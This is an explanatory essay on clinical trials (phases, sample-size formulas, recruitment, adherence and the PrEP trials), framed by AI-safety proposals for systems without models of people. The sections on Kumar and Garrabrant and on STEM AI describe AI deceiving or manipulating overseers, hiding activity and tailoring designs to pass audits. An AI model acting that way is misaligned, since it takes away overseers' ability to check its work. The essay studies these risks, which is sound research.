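# Clinical trials and human behavior: how much of drug development could an AI without models of people do?

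## Clinical trials and the idea of an AI without models of people

A clinical trial is a study in which researchers give people a treatment and measure what happens to them. Regulators require several trials before a company may sell a new medicine, so drug development has two stages. The preclinical stage is all the work before the first human dose. Researchers choose a target (a molecule in the body, usually a protein, whose activity they want to change), design a compound that acts on it, and test the compound in laboratory dishes and animals. In the clinical stage, they test it in people in three successive phases, and then a regulator decides whether to approve it.

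Some researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, have proposed building systems that learn a great deal of science and as little as possible about human minds. Drug discovery looks like a good use for such a system, since designing a molecule is mostly chemistry and biology. Clinical trials also depend on how people behave. People have to agree to join, and then they take their pills or forget them, report how they feel, wonder whether they got the real drug, and sometimes leave before the end.

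### From target to approval

In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving a new drug to anyone. *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, lists what the application must contain, including results from animal studies, with toxicity data, details of manufacturing, plans for the proposed trials, and data from any earlier research in people. The guide also explains that preclinical research answers basic questions about safety but cannot replace studies of how the drug interacts with the human body.

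In Phase 1, investigators give the drug to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to learn whether it is safe and how the body "tolerates and processes it" (*Clinical Trial Phases*, from the drug company AbbVie). Much of this happens in controlled settings, such as a company's own research unit, where staff can give each dose and draw blood on schedule.

Phase 2 moves to people who have the disease. According to *Phases of Clinical Trials*, by the research charity BrightFocus, it aims to find the right dose and to see whether the drug works against the disease. Companies often split the phase into a smaller Phase 2a trial that looks for a first sign of benefit and a larger Phase 2b trial that compares doses. *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a RAPS textbook for people who work in drug regulation, calls Phase 2b the definitive dose-finding trial.

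Approval usually rests on Phase 3, a large comparison of the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The health-information site MedShadow, in *clinical research phase studies*, cites FDA figures of 300 to 3,000 participants, followed for one to four years. Phase 3 also supplies most of the safety data, because a side effect that affects one person in 500 will probably not appear among 100 patients on the drug but very probably will among 1,500. By this phase, most participants take the drug at home, unobserved. The company then submits its results to the regulator, whose staff weigh the benefits against the harms.

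### Randomization, intention-to-treat and the size of a trial

Suppose doctors gave a new blood-pressure drug to every patient who asked for it and compared those patients with the rest. The patients who asked might be younger, richer or more careful about what they eat, and any of these differences could lower blood pressure. Statisticians call this confounding, and Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) warn against simple comparisons of treated and untreated patients for this reason in *Statistical primer*, a guide for heart surgeons. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so differences between people, including those nobody thought to measure, even out on average. The people who do not get the drug, called the control group, receive a placebo (an inert copy) or the existing treatment, and their results indicate what would have happened without the new drug.

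Random assignment makes the groups comparable only if analysts keep them as they were assigned. Some people assigned to the drug will stop taking it. If analysts moved those people into the control group or excluded them, confounding would return, because people who stop may well be sicker or less careful than people who continue. Analysts therefore usually use intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they then took.

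Intention-to-treat analysis can shrink the difference that a trial is designed to detect. The Arterial Revascularization Trial is an example. According to Hickey and colleagues, it randomized 3,102 patients to a heart bypass using either one or two arteries from the chest. The investigators expected 25% of patients to die in the one-artery group and 20% in the two-artery group. But 16.4% of the patients assigned to two arteries did not get that operation, and 3.9% of the other group also departed from their assignment. If all of these patients had received the other operation, the difference in treatment between the groups would have been only about 80% of what the investigators intended, and the expected difference in deaths would have shrunk from five percentage points to about four. Analysts who use intention-to-treat accept this smaller difference to keep the comparison fair.

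A smaller difference is harder to see, and the formula for the size of a trial gives the exact cost. For two groups of equal size, and an outcome such as blood pressure that varies along a scale, Hickey and colleagues give

n = 2 (z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group. The symbol d is the smallest difference between the two group averages that the researchers want to be able to detect. The symbol s is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how widely people's results scatter around their average; the formula assumes the same scatter in both groups. The other two numbers come from the bell curve. With z_a at 1.960, a trial of a useless drug will produce a "significant" difference, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time (a 5% two-sided error). With z_b at 0.842, a trial of a drug that truly has the effect d will detect it 80% of the time. Statisticians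 call that chance the trial's power.

The average result of n people has variance s²/n across trials, so the difference between two such averages has variance 2s²/n and a typical error of s√(2/n). Researchers call a difference significant when it exceeds 1.960 typical errors. For a real effect to reach significance 80% of the time, its true size d must exceed that threshold by another 0.842 typical errors. So d must equal (z_a + z_b) × s√(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula.

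The running example from here on is a drug with an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the drug lowers it by 3 mmHg on average. Then n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.3², a little over 174, so the trial needs 175 people per group, or 350 in all. These settings are ordinary. Researchers planning a study of care for depression around childbirth in urban China used the same effect, error and power in *Developing and evaluating an interprofessional shared decision-making care model*, and rounded down to 174 per group.

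Because the required number of participants is inversely proportional to the square of d, halving the effect to 0.15 standard deviations quadruples the trial, to 698 people per group. If the effect stays at 3 mmHg but the standard deviation is one fifth larger, the number per group rises from 175 to 252. Some of the scatter, and some of the size of the difference, depends on what participants do, even in trials of drugs that have nothing to do with the mind.

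### Why some researchers want to keep people out of the model

The safety idea goes back to *Thoughts on Human Models* by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Much research on making AGI safe had the system learn what people want from their choices, statements or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant used the term "human models" for models of what people want and for models that imitate other parts of human thought or conduct. Generally, a human model is a representation inside an AI system of how people think, choose, feel or judge. A human-model-free AI is one whose builders have kept such representations to a minimum.

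Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly that human models would make an AGI's work harder to check. Suppose an AGI designs a mass transit system for a city, and engineers examine the design before anyone builds it. If the AGI knows about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the engineers probably looks good because it is good. If the AGI also has a detailed model of what engineers approve of, the design may look good because the AGI has fitted it to their approval. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits, because the engineers are judging the design by the same standard that shaped it. They compare it to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, whose scores become a worse measure of learning as they rise. They concede that avoiding human models does not remove the problem, because engineers who repeatedly reject and repair a faulty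 system will also select for faults they cannot see. They think this pressure is weaker because it acts between versions of the system and not inside it.

The second worry is bugs. Kumar and Garrabrant assume that the first AGI may differ from its design through plain mistakes, and ask which mistakes would be worst. A system that pursued puzzle solving without limit would be bad, but one whose goal referred to human preferences with the sign flipped could be much worse. A small-scale version of this happened at OpenAI, when a bug reversed the reward for a language model being trained on human ratings. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent prose.

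Manipulation belongs in the same category. Hiding activity from overseers or persuading them is much easier with a good psychological model of them, and Kumar and Garrabrant write that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space". Readers of the essay criticised this claim more than most. One asked whether anyone would say that a police analyst's simple statistical model, trained to predict which crimes detectives will solve, is close to a system that commits the perfect crime. The objection is fair against small models, and Garrabrant later restated what he meant by closeness. In 2021 he said the danger is that an overseer can't tell modelling people from manipulating them. He argued that a person inspecting a system's internals might be able to separate thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but have no hope of separating honest thoughts about people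 from manipulative ones.

The two authors gave further reasons, including that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. They also listed difficulties with their own position, chiefly that such a system may be hard to put to use and that almost any task contains some information about people. They did not consider the arguments decisive.

### STEM AI and the problem of oversight

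In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, developed the idea into a design he called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these subjects and inspect its internals to ensure that its reasoning stayed within them. Hubinger argued that a system with no complex model of human behavior would be much less able to deceive people. He acknowledged that such a model might still build another model that was not confined to those subjects. STEM AI also could not help researchers align later systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on not modelling people. Its appeal was economic, since solving problems such as protein folding could bring enormous gains without any human modelling. Hubinger's examples of the benefits included cures for major illnesses.

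Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, debated the approach with Garrabrant in 2021. Shah first argued that how much a system learns about people depends on its task, not on how developers train it. Physics requires little such knowledge, while sales and marketing require a great deal. Garrabrant answered that the training method matters too, because many safety plans have humans judge how a system reasons as well as what it concludes, and the system has to learn a good deal about those judges to satisfy them. Shah came to agree. He guessed that this kind of feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, though he said he had made up the figure.

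Garrabrant took this point as a reason to look for methods that do without such judges. Shah, summarizing the conversation afterwards, gave it as the main counterargument to the whole approach. If overseeing a system's thinking teaches it about the overseers, then a ban on human models also bans that oversight, which might have made the system much safer. They disagreed mainly because Shah was fairly optimistic about how well oversight works and Garrabrant was not. Neither thought STEM AI likely to succeed, though both accepted that narrow superhuman science without human models is possible, and Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

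### The idea in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since taken the opposite approach, and today's leading general-purpose AI systems contain many models of people. They are built on language models, which learn by predicting the next words of an enormous body of human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what this training demands with a story in which a man quietly wants the same promotion as the ex-colleague who has asked him for a reference. To continue the story plausibly, a language model has to represent what each of them wants and believes, much as an author must model the characters' psychology. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains, but their point that predicting human text teaches a system about humans does not depend on the rest of the account.

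The closest current proposal to STEM AI is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It is also meant to speed up science, but its designers want to remove the pursuit of goals rather than models of people. It would explain observations and answer questions with stated uncertainty, and would not act in the world. Because people lie and make mistakes, it would also have to separate the truth of a statement from the fact that somebody made it. To do this well, it would still need some model of people that explains why they say false things. *AI Safety* (2026) restates the plan, in which the system would weigh people's claims and goals without adopting them, and would avoid the human drives that models may pick up by imitating human text. The survey *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists such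 designs among approaches that depart significantly from the standard recipe for training leading models.

Two other lines of work bear on whether anyone could build a system that lacks a whole subject. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model trained only on, say, validated physics simulations is less likely to give confident wrong answers on matters it never learned. Its argument is about reliability and doesn't mention manipulation, but it supports building a similar system. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed one subject from language models by filtering individual word fragments in the training text. For their largest models, the filter slowed learning of the unwanted subject by a factor of 7,000, measured in computation, and the method became more effective as models grew.

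The researchers removed medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. Human behavior would be much harder to remove, because it has no vocabulary of its own and appears in nearly everything people write. Still, their result makes it more plausible than it was in 2020 that developers could choose what a large model does not know.

### Bodies and conduct

A drug developer who wanted to use an AI without models of people would first have to decide which facts about people it may have. Some are facts about the body: the sequence of the genome, the shape of a receptor, how fast the liver breaks down a compound. Others concern minds and behavior, such as whether a person who feels well will keep taking a tablet every morning, or how someone who expects relief will rate their pain. Researchers already build models specifically of human behavior. Those in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition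 and Behaviour* (2026) were trained on Psych-101, a public collection of people's responses in published psychology experiments, to predict what people will choose in laboratory tasks. These models contain no physiology, and a model of drug metabolism can be excellent without any data on human choices.

Read strictly, the proposals would bar both kinds of knowledge, but the reasons behind them do not require that. Hubinger's system was to think only about abstract problems, and the human genome is hardly abstract, since a capable reader could infer from it that a species with a large brain exists. An AI under that rule could do chemistry but could not design a drug for humans. Kumar and Garrabrant, however, feared systems that could anticipate what people approve of, overlook or fall for, and a table of liver enzymes is almost no help with that. In the discussion under their essay, one reader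 proposed quantum field theory as the benchmark for knowledge truly free of human models. Another replied that the purpose was to avoid particular hazards, and that a definition was wrong if it left only fundamental physics as safe.

On the looser reading, a human-model-free AI may know human biology in full but should know as little as possible about how people think and act. The boundary is not perfectly clean, since a painkiller trial needs both a bodily fact, how tightly the drug binds to its receptor, and a partly mental one, how much relief patients report. On another forum thread, a commenter was told that confining an AI to a scientific sandbox would barely reduce its performance, and replied that this holds until someone wants it to improve medicine. With biology allowed, such a system seems able to do preclinical work. Whether it could also do clinical work depends on how much participants'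 behavior matters to a trial, and on whether the people running the trial could handle that part themselves.

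## Recruitment and consent

A trial cannot begin until enough people agree to take part, and the running example needs 350. The researchers write the eligibility criteria, look for candidates, invite them, ask for their consent, screen them and randomize those who remain. Only some of the decisions in these steps depend on what a patient thinks or feels.

### Who decides at each step

The sponsor, usually the company that owns the drug, decides who may join. Its eligibility criteria might require an age between 40 and 75, blood pressure above a certain level and healthy kidneys, which are nearly all facts about the body. Sponsors use criteria to keep out people whom the drug might harm and to make participants more alike, which reduces variation in the results. But each extra criterion leaves fewer people to ask. *Growth in eligibility criteria content and failure to accrue* covers 1,197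 cancer trials with ties to the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) that began between 2008 and 2018. Over those years the criteria grew longer and a larger share of trials failed for lack of participants, though this does not prove that one caused the other.

Doctors and research nurses then look for candidates at the trial's sites, the hospitals and clinics that take part. Whether patients join depends a lot on where they get their care. McKinsey's *Accelerating clinical trials to improve biopharma R&D productivity* estimates that 6% of US cancer patients join a trial, 19% at NCI centers and 4% elsewhere. Many patients do not know that they could join a trial. In a 2001 survey described in Clinical Trials Arena's *Today nearly 80% of clinical trials fail to meet their enrolment timelines*, 85% of cancer patients had been unaware or unsure at diagnosis that a trial was an option. Three quarters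 of those patients said they would have been willing to enroll, but the real share would probably have been lower, because it is easier to say yes in a survey than to join a trial.

Whether a candidate is invited to join a trial often depends on their doctor, who may have little reason to bring it up. McKinsey notes that the US government's health insurance agency assesses most physicians with a points system that gives little credit for research. *Recruitment, consent and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials* (Jacques, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) cites strong evidence from a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of earlier studies, that phoning people who did not answer a postal invitation improves recruitment.

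To obtain informed consent, staff must explain the trial's purpose, its risks, the alternatives and the right to leave at any time. The patient then signs or declines. The same Cochrane review found that open trials, in which participants know what they are getting, recruit better than blinded trials with a placebo. Some patients evidently dislike the chance of an inert pill, or dislike not knowing. A sponsor could recruit faster by dropping the placebo, but then participants' hopes could affect what they report. In Jacques and colleagues' own sample, placebo trials recruited 0.84 participants per site per month and the others 1.03, a gap that chance could explain, so keeping the placebo may slow recruitment only slightly.

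Distance and trust also affect recruitment. *The unsustainability of clinical trials and need for transformative change*, a sponsored article in Clinical Trials Arena, cites Milken Institute research that found people in farming counties are more likely than city dwellers to have to travel over 60 miles to a trial. In focus groups that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held in 2011, members of the public generally spoke negatively about taking part, but their attitudes changed significantly once they learned more.

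Payment has a less predictable effect, which can't be worked out from the dollar amount alone. *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation* (Scott Halpern and colleagues, 2021) randomly varied the payment offered to people for joining two real trials. In a trial of ways to quit smoking, 22% agreed to join for no money, 36% for $200 and 47% for $500. In a trial that encouraged hospital patients to walk, offers of up to $300 made no significant difference.

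After consent, staff run the tests that the eligibility criteria require, and a blood result can exclude someone who badly wants to join. Those who qualify are then randomly assigned to the drug or the placebo. Staff must not be able to see the next assignment, because a doctor who knew that the next person would get the placebo might hold back a very sick patient, which would make the two groups differ.

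### A worked funnel

*Audit of screen failure in 15 randomised studies* gives rates for most of these steps, from a low- or middle-income country. Staff there screened 7,481 people and enrolled 3,666 of them, or 49%. Among the 3,815 they did not enroll, 54.9% failed to meet the criteria, 22.2% declined the treatment and 6.2% were unwilling to stay near the trial site. The remainder had joined another study, were in poor general health, had gone to a different hospital, had died or had other reasons. At these rates, the running example would look like this:

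| Step | People lost | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Staff screen candidates | | 714 |
| Candidate does not meet the criteria | 200 | 514 |
| Candidate declines the treatment | 81 | 433 |
| Candidate will not stay near the site | 23 | 410 |
| Other reasons | 60 | 350 |

Of the 514 people who met the criteria, 350 (68%) joined. Jacques and colleagues found a similar rate when they reviewed 388 randomized trials that Britain's public research funder had paid for. In the typical trial, 72% of eligible patients consented and entered. The middle half of the trials ranged from 50% to 88%, so enrolling 350 participants might require anywhere from about 400 to 700 eligible patients.

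Large drug companies lose fewer people at screening. *Enrollment Performance* (Getz, 2012) describes data from 151 Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, collected by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. On average, the trials screened 928 patients and enrolled 622, or 67%. At that rate, the example would need only about 522 candidates.

Patients' own choices account for 104 of the 364 losses in the table, a little under 30%. The true share is larger, because the table covers only people whom staff had begun to assess, and so leaves out those who never heard of the trial or threw away an invitation letter.

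Refusals also slow enrollment. The typical trial in Jacques and colleagues' review had 17 sites and enrolled 0.95 participants per site per month. At that pace, enrolling 350 people would take about 22 months. If the share of eligible patients who agreed fell from 72% to 50% and nothing else changed, it would take about 31 months.

### How long enrollment takes, and how often it falls short

Median enrollment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, according to an executive at IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data, in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Most of the increase came from the large number of cancer trials, which enroll slowly, although cancer trials themselves became slightly faster that year.

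McKinsey found that the number of participants each site enrolled per month in Phase 3 trials fell by 14% in cancer and by 54% in other diseases between 2012–2014 and 2021–2023. Part of the reason is competition among trials. Those that started in 2022 aimed to enroll 2.6 million people in total, up from 2.2 million for those that started in 2019. Some of the delay also comes before staff approach any patient. The British government now tracks whether commercial drug trials recruit their first participant within 150 days of applying for approval (*UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators*).

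Many trials never reach their recruitment target. Jacques and colleagues reviewed publicly funded British trials, only 29% of which tested drugs. The funder had checked beforehand that the trials looked feasible. Of these trials, 53% reached their original target. The figure rises to 63% when measured against the final target, because 30% of the trials had changed their target along the way and two thirds of those had lowered it. A third of all the trials extended their recruitment period.

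Surgical trials do worse at recruiting patients. *Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment* (Shadbolt, Naufal and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,542 randomized trials in surgical patients, all registered between 2010 and 2014. Only 46% met their original enrollment target. Company sponsorship made little difference, as 48% of company-sponsored trials met the target and 45% of the others did. Organizers abandoned about a fifth of the trials, and the typical abandoned trial had enrolled seven of a planned 90 people. Poor enrollment is also the reason researchers most often give for stopping a trial early.

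Trials that finish with too few people lose power. Among the surgical trials that finished short of their target, the median shortfall was 31%. In the running example, that would leave about 121 people per group instead of 175, and the chance of detecting the drug's real effect would fall from 80% to about 64%.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Articles about the drug industry often say that 80% of clinical trials run late. The claim dates to at least 2012 or so, when Clinical Trials Arena put "nearly 80%" in a headline without a source. Pharmaceutical Executive opened an article with it, then quoted the head of a patient-recruitment firm. *Solving the Problem of Clinical Research Enrollment* (2022), from WCG, a company that sells services to trials, credits "up to 80 percent" to WCG's own data and unnamed other studies. McKinsey gives the same figure as an estimate, and the academic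 review *Enhancing Patient Centricity and Advancing Innovation in Clinical Research* repeats it as fact.

Harris (2026), in *If Everyone Claims to Accelerate Clinical Trials*, puts the share of trials that miss their enrollment timelines at 80–85% and credits the Tufts center. But when Getz reported the center's data in 2012, 53% of trials had missed their timelines, and one in six of all trials had taken more than twice as long as planned to enroll. Getz thought 53% was probably too low, because companies sometimes revise a timeline during a trial and it was hard to tell how often they had done so. He also mentioned a survey in which several hundred sites estimated, from impression rather than a count, that more than 90% of trials were delayed.

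The figures also change meaning as people repeat them. In ACRP's *'Wishful Thinking' Undermines Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2019), a university research manager says that 11% of trials never enroll anyone and 37% never meet their target. Tufts CSDD's *89% of trials meet enrollment, but timelines slip, half of sites under-enroll* (2013) gives the same two percentages for the sites within a trial, and most trials eventually met their targets. Getz describes an earlier example from 2000, when a speaker at a small conference in Philadelphia said, based on interviews with managers, that 20% of sites enroll nobody. People in the industry were still quoting that figure a decade later. The Tufts data put the share at 11%.

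A careful count comes closest to 80% in surgery, where Shadbolt and colleagues found that only 20% of trials finished within their planned time. Half finished late, and the rest were abandoned or still running past their planned end date. But they measured completion of the whole trial, which includes follow-up as well as enrollment. For company-sponsored Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, the best-supported claim is that somewhat more than half miss their enrollment timelines, based on trials from 2008 to 2010.

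### Who volunteers, and what they leave out

Randomization makes the groups in a trial similar to each other, but participants can still differ from the patients who will later take the drug. In 2015 Tessa Kennedy-Martin and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that had compared trial participants with ordinary patients in cardiology, mental health and cancer. In 37 of them, the researchers concluded that the participants were not representative. Trial participants tended to be younger and healthier, partly because of the eligibility criteria and partly because of who volunteers.

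Differences between volunteers and patients can change how much good a drug appears to do. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of strokes, and 4% of the volunteers would have had a stroke without it. It then spares one volunteer in 100. If the patients who take it after approval are older and sicker, with a risk of 8%, it spares two in 100. Side effects may also be more common in frail patients, and a trial that excluded those patients cannot measure the difference. To correct for this, an analyst needs to know how participants differ from patients, mostly in age, other illnesses and test results. Traits that nobody records, such as how careful or trusting someone is, are harder to correct for.

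Healthy volunteers in Phase 1 trials get no medical benefit, so companies pay them, sometimes thousands of dollars for a stay of a week or two. The money gives them a reason to hide anything that would exclude them, such as an illness, a medicine or another recent trial. For *Concealment and Fabrication by Experienced Research Subjects* (2013), Eric Devine and colleagues interviewed 100 people who had joined at least two studies in the previous year, not all of them Phase 1 trials. Three quarters admitted that they had at some time concealed health information to get into a study. About a third had hidden a health problem and 28% a prescribed medicine. A quarter had exaggerated symptoms, and 14% had pretended to have a condition they did not have. People who join only one trial in their lives surely lie less than these frequent participants.

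Concealment distorts both safety and efficacy results. A volunteer secretly still taking another trial's drug may have a bad reaction that the investigators blame on the new one. In a later trial, people who only pretend to have the disease cannot get better from it, so they reduce the average effect. If 10% of the participants in the running example were pretending, the effect would fall from 0.3 to 0.27 standard deviations, and the trial would need 216 people per group instead of 175.

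Investigators can catch some deception by volunteers without understanding how people lie. Urine tests detect many drugs. In Britain, Phase 1 units check a shared database, the Over-volunteering Prevention System (TOPS), to see whether volunteers have recently been in another trial. Exaggerated pain or low mood is harder to catch because the only evidence is what the person says.

### Matching patients to trials with AI

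Matching a patient to a trial means comparing two documents, the patient's medical record and the trial's eligibility criteria. This is slow work for staff, and language models are good at it. *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, by Qiao Jin and colleagues at the NIH, described an early example, TrialGPT, in 2024. Given a written summary of a patient, TrialGPT searches a large collection of trials for plausible ones. It then judges whether the patient meets each trial's criteria, one at a time, explains each judgment and ranks the trials.

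TrialGPT, a system that uses large language models to match patients to clinical trials, was tested on 183 synthetic patients. Its search step kept more than 90% of the relevant trials while discarding more than 94% of the collection. When doctors checked 1,015 of its judgments on single criteria, 87.3% were correct, close to the doctors' own accuracy. In a small user test, it cut screening time by about 43%. These tests measured speed and accuracy, and no patients were enrolled in a trial.

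In *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models* (2025), Ozan Unlu and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, randomly divided 4,476 patients who might qualify for a heart-failure trial into two halves. Staff reviewed the records of one half by hand. For the other half, a language model read the notes first and staff checked its findings. The AI-assisted review identified 458 eligible patients, of whom 35 enrolled, compared with 284 and 19 for the manual review.

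The model nearly doubled enrollment by finding more eligible patients and finding them sooner. It had much less effect on whether those patients joined. About 8% of the eligible patients in the model's half enrolled, compared with about 7% in the manual half, a difference well within chance. The rest did not join because staff never reached them, because they refused, or for some other reason.

Formation Bio, a firm that buys promising drugs and runs the trials itself, says AI can save up to 50% of a trial's time, not counting the period when patients are taking the drug. It attributes the savings to faster patient recruitment, regulatory filings and matching of drugs to diseases (Perrigo, 2026, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*). McKinsey says that models which predict which sites will enroll fastest can typically speed up recruitment by 15 to 20%. Both figures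 come from the companies themselves.

A patient's medical record holds most of what a system needs to match them to trials. For example, checking whether kidney function is above a cutoff does not require knowing the patient's attitudes. The exceptions are criteria that call for a judgment about conduct, such as whether the investigator expects the person to keep appointments. TrialGPT and its successors run on general language models, which have learned a great deal about people because of how developers build them, but the task does not require that knowledge. A system without models of people could do much of the matching from laboratory values and diagnostic codes, although it would have more trouble with doctors' free-text notes, which contain many remarks about what patients said and did.

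Informing a patient about a trial requires knowing how he understands it. A nurse has to notice if he thinks "randomized" means "careless", or if he is nodding because he wants to please his doctor. The same knowledge can be used to persuade patients to sign. A system trained on which explanations led patients to sign would learn what people trust and what they overlook, which is the kind of knowledge Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out of powerful AI. Its developer also couldn't tell from its success rate whether patients had understood the trial or only liked how it sounded.

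## Whether participants take the drug

In the running example, staff randomize 350 participants, give each one a supply of tablets and send them home. Some people take every dose, some forget a few, and some take none and don't mention it. Adherence is the extent to which participants take the drug as the protocol says. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps all of them in the comparison, so the lower the adherence, the weaker a working drug looks.

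### How missed doses weaken a result

Suppose a fraction c of the drug group takes the drug and gets its full benefit d, while the rest take none and get no benefit. The average benefit in the group is then cd, so the expected difference from the placebo group is cd instead of d. The sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference, so the trial needs 1/c² times as many people.

In the running example, 70% adherence cuts the effect from 0.3 standard deviations to 0.21, so the trial needs about 356 people per group instead of 175. At the typical pace of the British trials in the last section, enrolling them would take about 44 months instead of 22. If the sponsor had assumed perfect adherence and enrolled only 175 people per group, the trial would have about a 50% chance of detecting a drug that works.

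| Share taking the drug | Effect the trial sees (standard deviations) | People needed per group | Power with 175 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 175 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.27 | 216 | 71% |
| 80% | 0.24 | 273 | 61% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 356 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 698 | 29% |
| 30% | 0.09 | 1,938 | 13% |

The formula treats adherence as all or nothing, but many people take some of their doses. Someone who takes 70% of the tablets may keep nearly all the benefit if the drug stays in the body for days, or lose much more than 30% of it if the drug wears off in hours. The formula also assumes that nobody in the control group gets the drug. If some of them do, analysts must subtract that fraction from c, as in the heart-bypass trial described earlier.

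The assumption most likely to fail is that people who skip the drug would have benefited from it as much as those who take it. If the people at greatest risk are the most likely to skip it, the effect falls below cd. The formula also leaves out the variance added by mixing people who benefit with people who don't, but at 70% adherence this raises the variance in the drug group by less than 2%.

Sponsors often leave adherence out of their published results. *Medication adherence in randomized controlled trials evaluating cardiovascular or mortality outcomes* (Murali, Mullan and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 22 trials that tested whether drugs patients took themselves could prevent heart disease or death in a total of 19,322 dialysis patients. Only five trials reported individual patients' adherence, which averaged 81% in the drug groups. At that level, a trial needs about 50% more participants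 than it would with full adherence.

None of the five found a benefit, but missed doses may not be the reason. The trials in the review that did find a benefit were much smaller, averaging about 230 patients compared with about 1,300 in the others, and published results from small trials are more likely to be false positives. Without adherence figures from the other 17, nobody can separate the two explanations.

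### One pill, three trials

HIV prevention is a clearer example, because the same pill succeeded in one trial and failed in two others. In pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), people who do not have HIV take antiviral drugs to avoid catching it. The pill combines tenofovir and emtricitabine, and some trials also tested tenofovir alone.

The Partners PrEP trial enrolled couples in Kenya and Uganda in which one partner had HIV and the other did not. Among the women who started without HIV, tenofovir alone cut infections by 71% and the combined pill cut them by 66%.

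The FEM-PrEP trial gave the combined pill or a placebo to 2,120 women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania. *Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Van Damme, Corneli and colleagues, 2012) reported 33 infections in the drug group and 35 in the placebo group. The organizers had stopped the trial early because the pill showed no sign of working.

VOICE was larger, with 5,029 women at 15 sites in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Its investigators tested both kinds of pill and a vaginal gel containing tenofovir, each against a placebo. Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues (2015) reported in *Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* that none of the three products significantly reduced infections. Women on tenofovir alone had more infections than women on placebo over the same period, 52 against 35, though chance could explain the difference.

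Ninety-one percent of the women in VOICE stayed to the end of the trial, but blood tests suggested that many rarely used the products they were given. In interviews, the women reported taking 90% of their doses, and the products they returned implied 86%. The laboratory tested stored blood from a random sample of the women who had received active products and found tenofovir in 30% of the samples from the tenofovir group, 29% from the combined-pill group and 25% from the gel group. In each group, at least half of the women tested had no drug in their blood at any quarterly visit.

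The preprint *Synthesis of protective oral PrEP adherence levels in cisgender women* (Zhang, Iannuzzi and colleagues, 2023) compares the trials using these blood results. It estimates that the combined pill prevents about 90% of infections among women who take at least some of it. Multiplying that figure by the share of samples containing the drug gives the reduction that the dilution formula predicts.

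| Combined pill | Partners PrEP | FEM-PrEP | VOICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples without the drug | 19% | 64% | 71% |
| Reduction in infections the formula predicts | 73% | 32% | 26% |
| Reduction found among women | 66% | 6% | none (4% more infections) |

The formula's match with the Partners PrEP result is weak evidence for it, because the 90% estimate comes partly from that trial. The other two trials are a fairer test, and both had worse results than the formula predicts. Those results are still compatible with the formula, because the margins of error include reductions in infections of up to 41% in FEM-PrEP and 27% in VOICE. FEM-PrEP had only 68 infections, so a true reduction of 32% would have been statistically significant only about a third of the time.

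The FEM-PrEP laboratory also used a higher cutoff than the others. A woman taking a pill about once a week could fall below it, so the 64% probably includes some occasional users.

The shortfall may also reflect who took the pills. Marrazzo and colleagues found that women with the drug in their blood were more often married, over 25 and mothers of more than one child. In the placebo groups, women with these traits were less likely to catch HIV. Suppose 30% of women take the pill and, even without it, their risk would be half that of the others. Without the drug, these women would have only about 18% of the infections, so a pill that is 90% effective would prevent about 16% of infections in the whole group, instead of the 27% it would prevent if all the women had the same risk.

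Some researchers proposed instead that women might need to take the pill more regularly than men who have sex with men, in whom it had already worked, because tenofovir reaches lower concentrations in vaginal than in rectal tissue. But Partners PrEP shows that the pill can protect women. Zhang and colleagues modeled several proposed differences between the sexes and found that each was either too small to matter or inconsistent with the trial results. They also found that women in the drug groups with no drug in their blood caught HIV at about the same rate as women on placebo, as the dilution formula assumes.

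### Why women joined and did not take the product

VOICE researchers later interviewed 171 former participants to find out why women had kept coming to the clinic without using the product (Katz, Mensch and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding women's motivations to participate in MTN-003/VOICE*). Some had already seen their own blood test results. Most had joined for their health. They wanted regular HIV tests, and many suspected that their partners had other partners. They also valued free check-ups and treatment. Few mentioned the money. Some who hadn't used the product stayed because they felt committed to the study, which to them meant coming to the visits.

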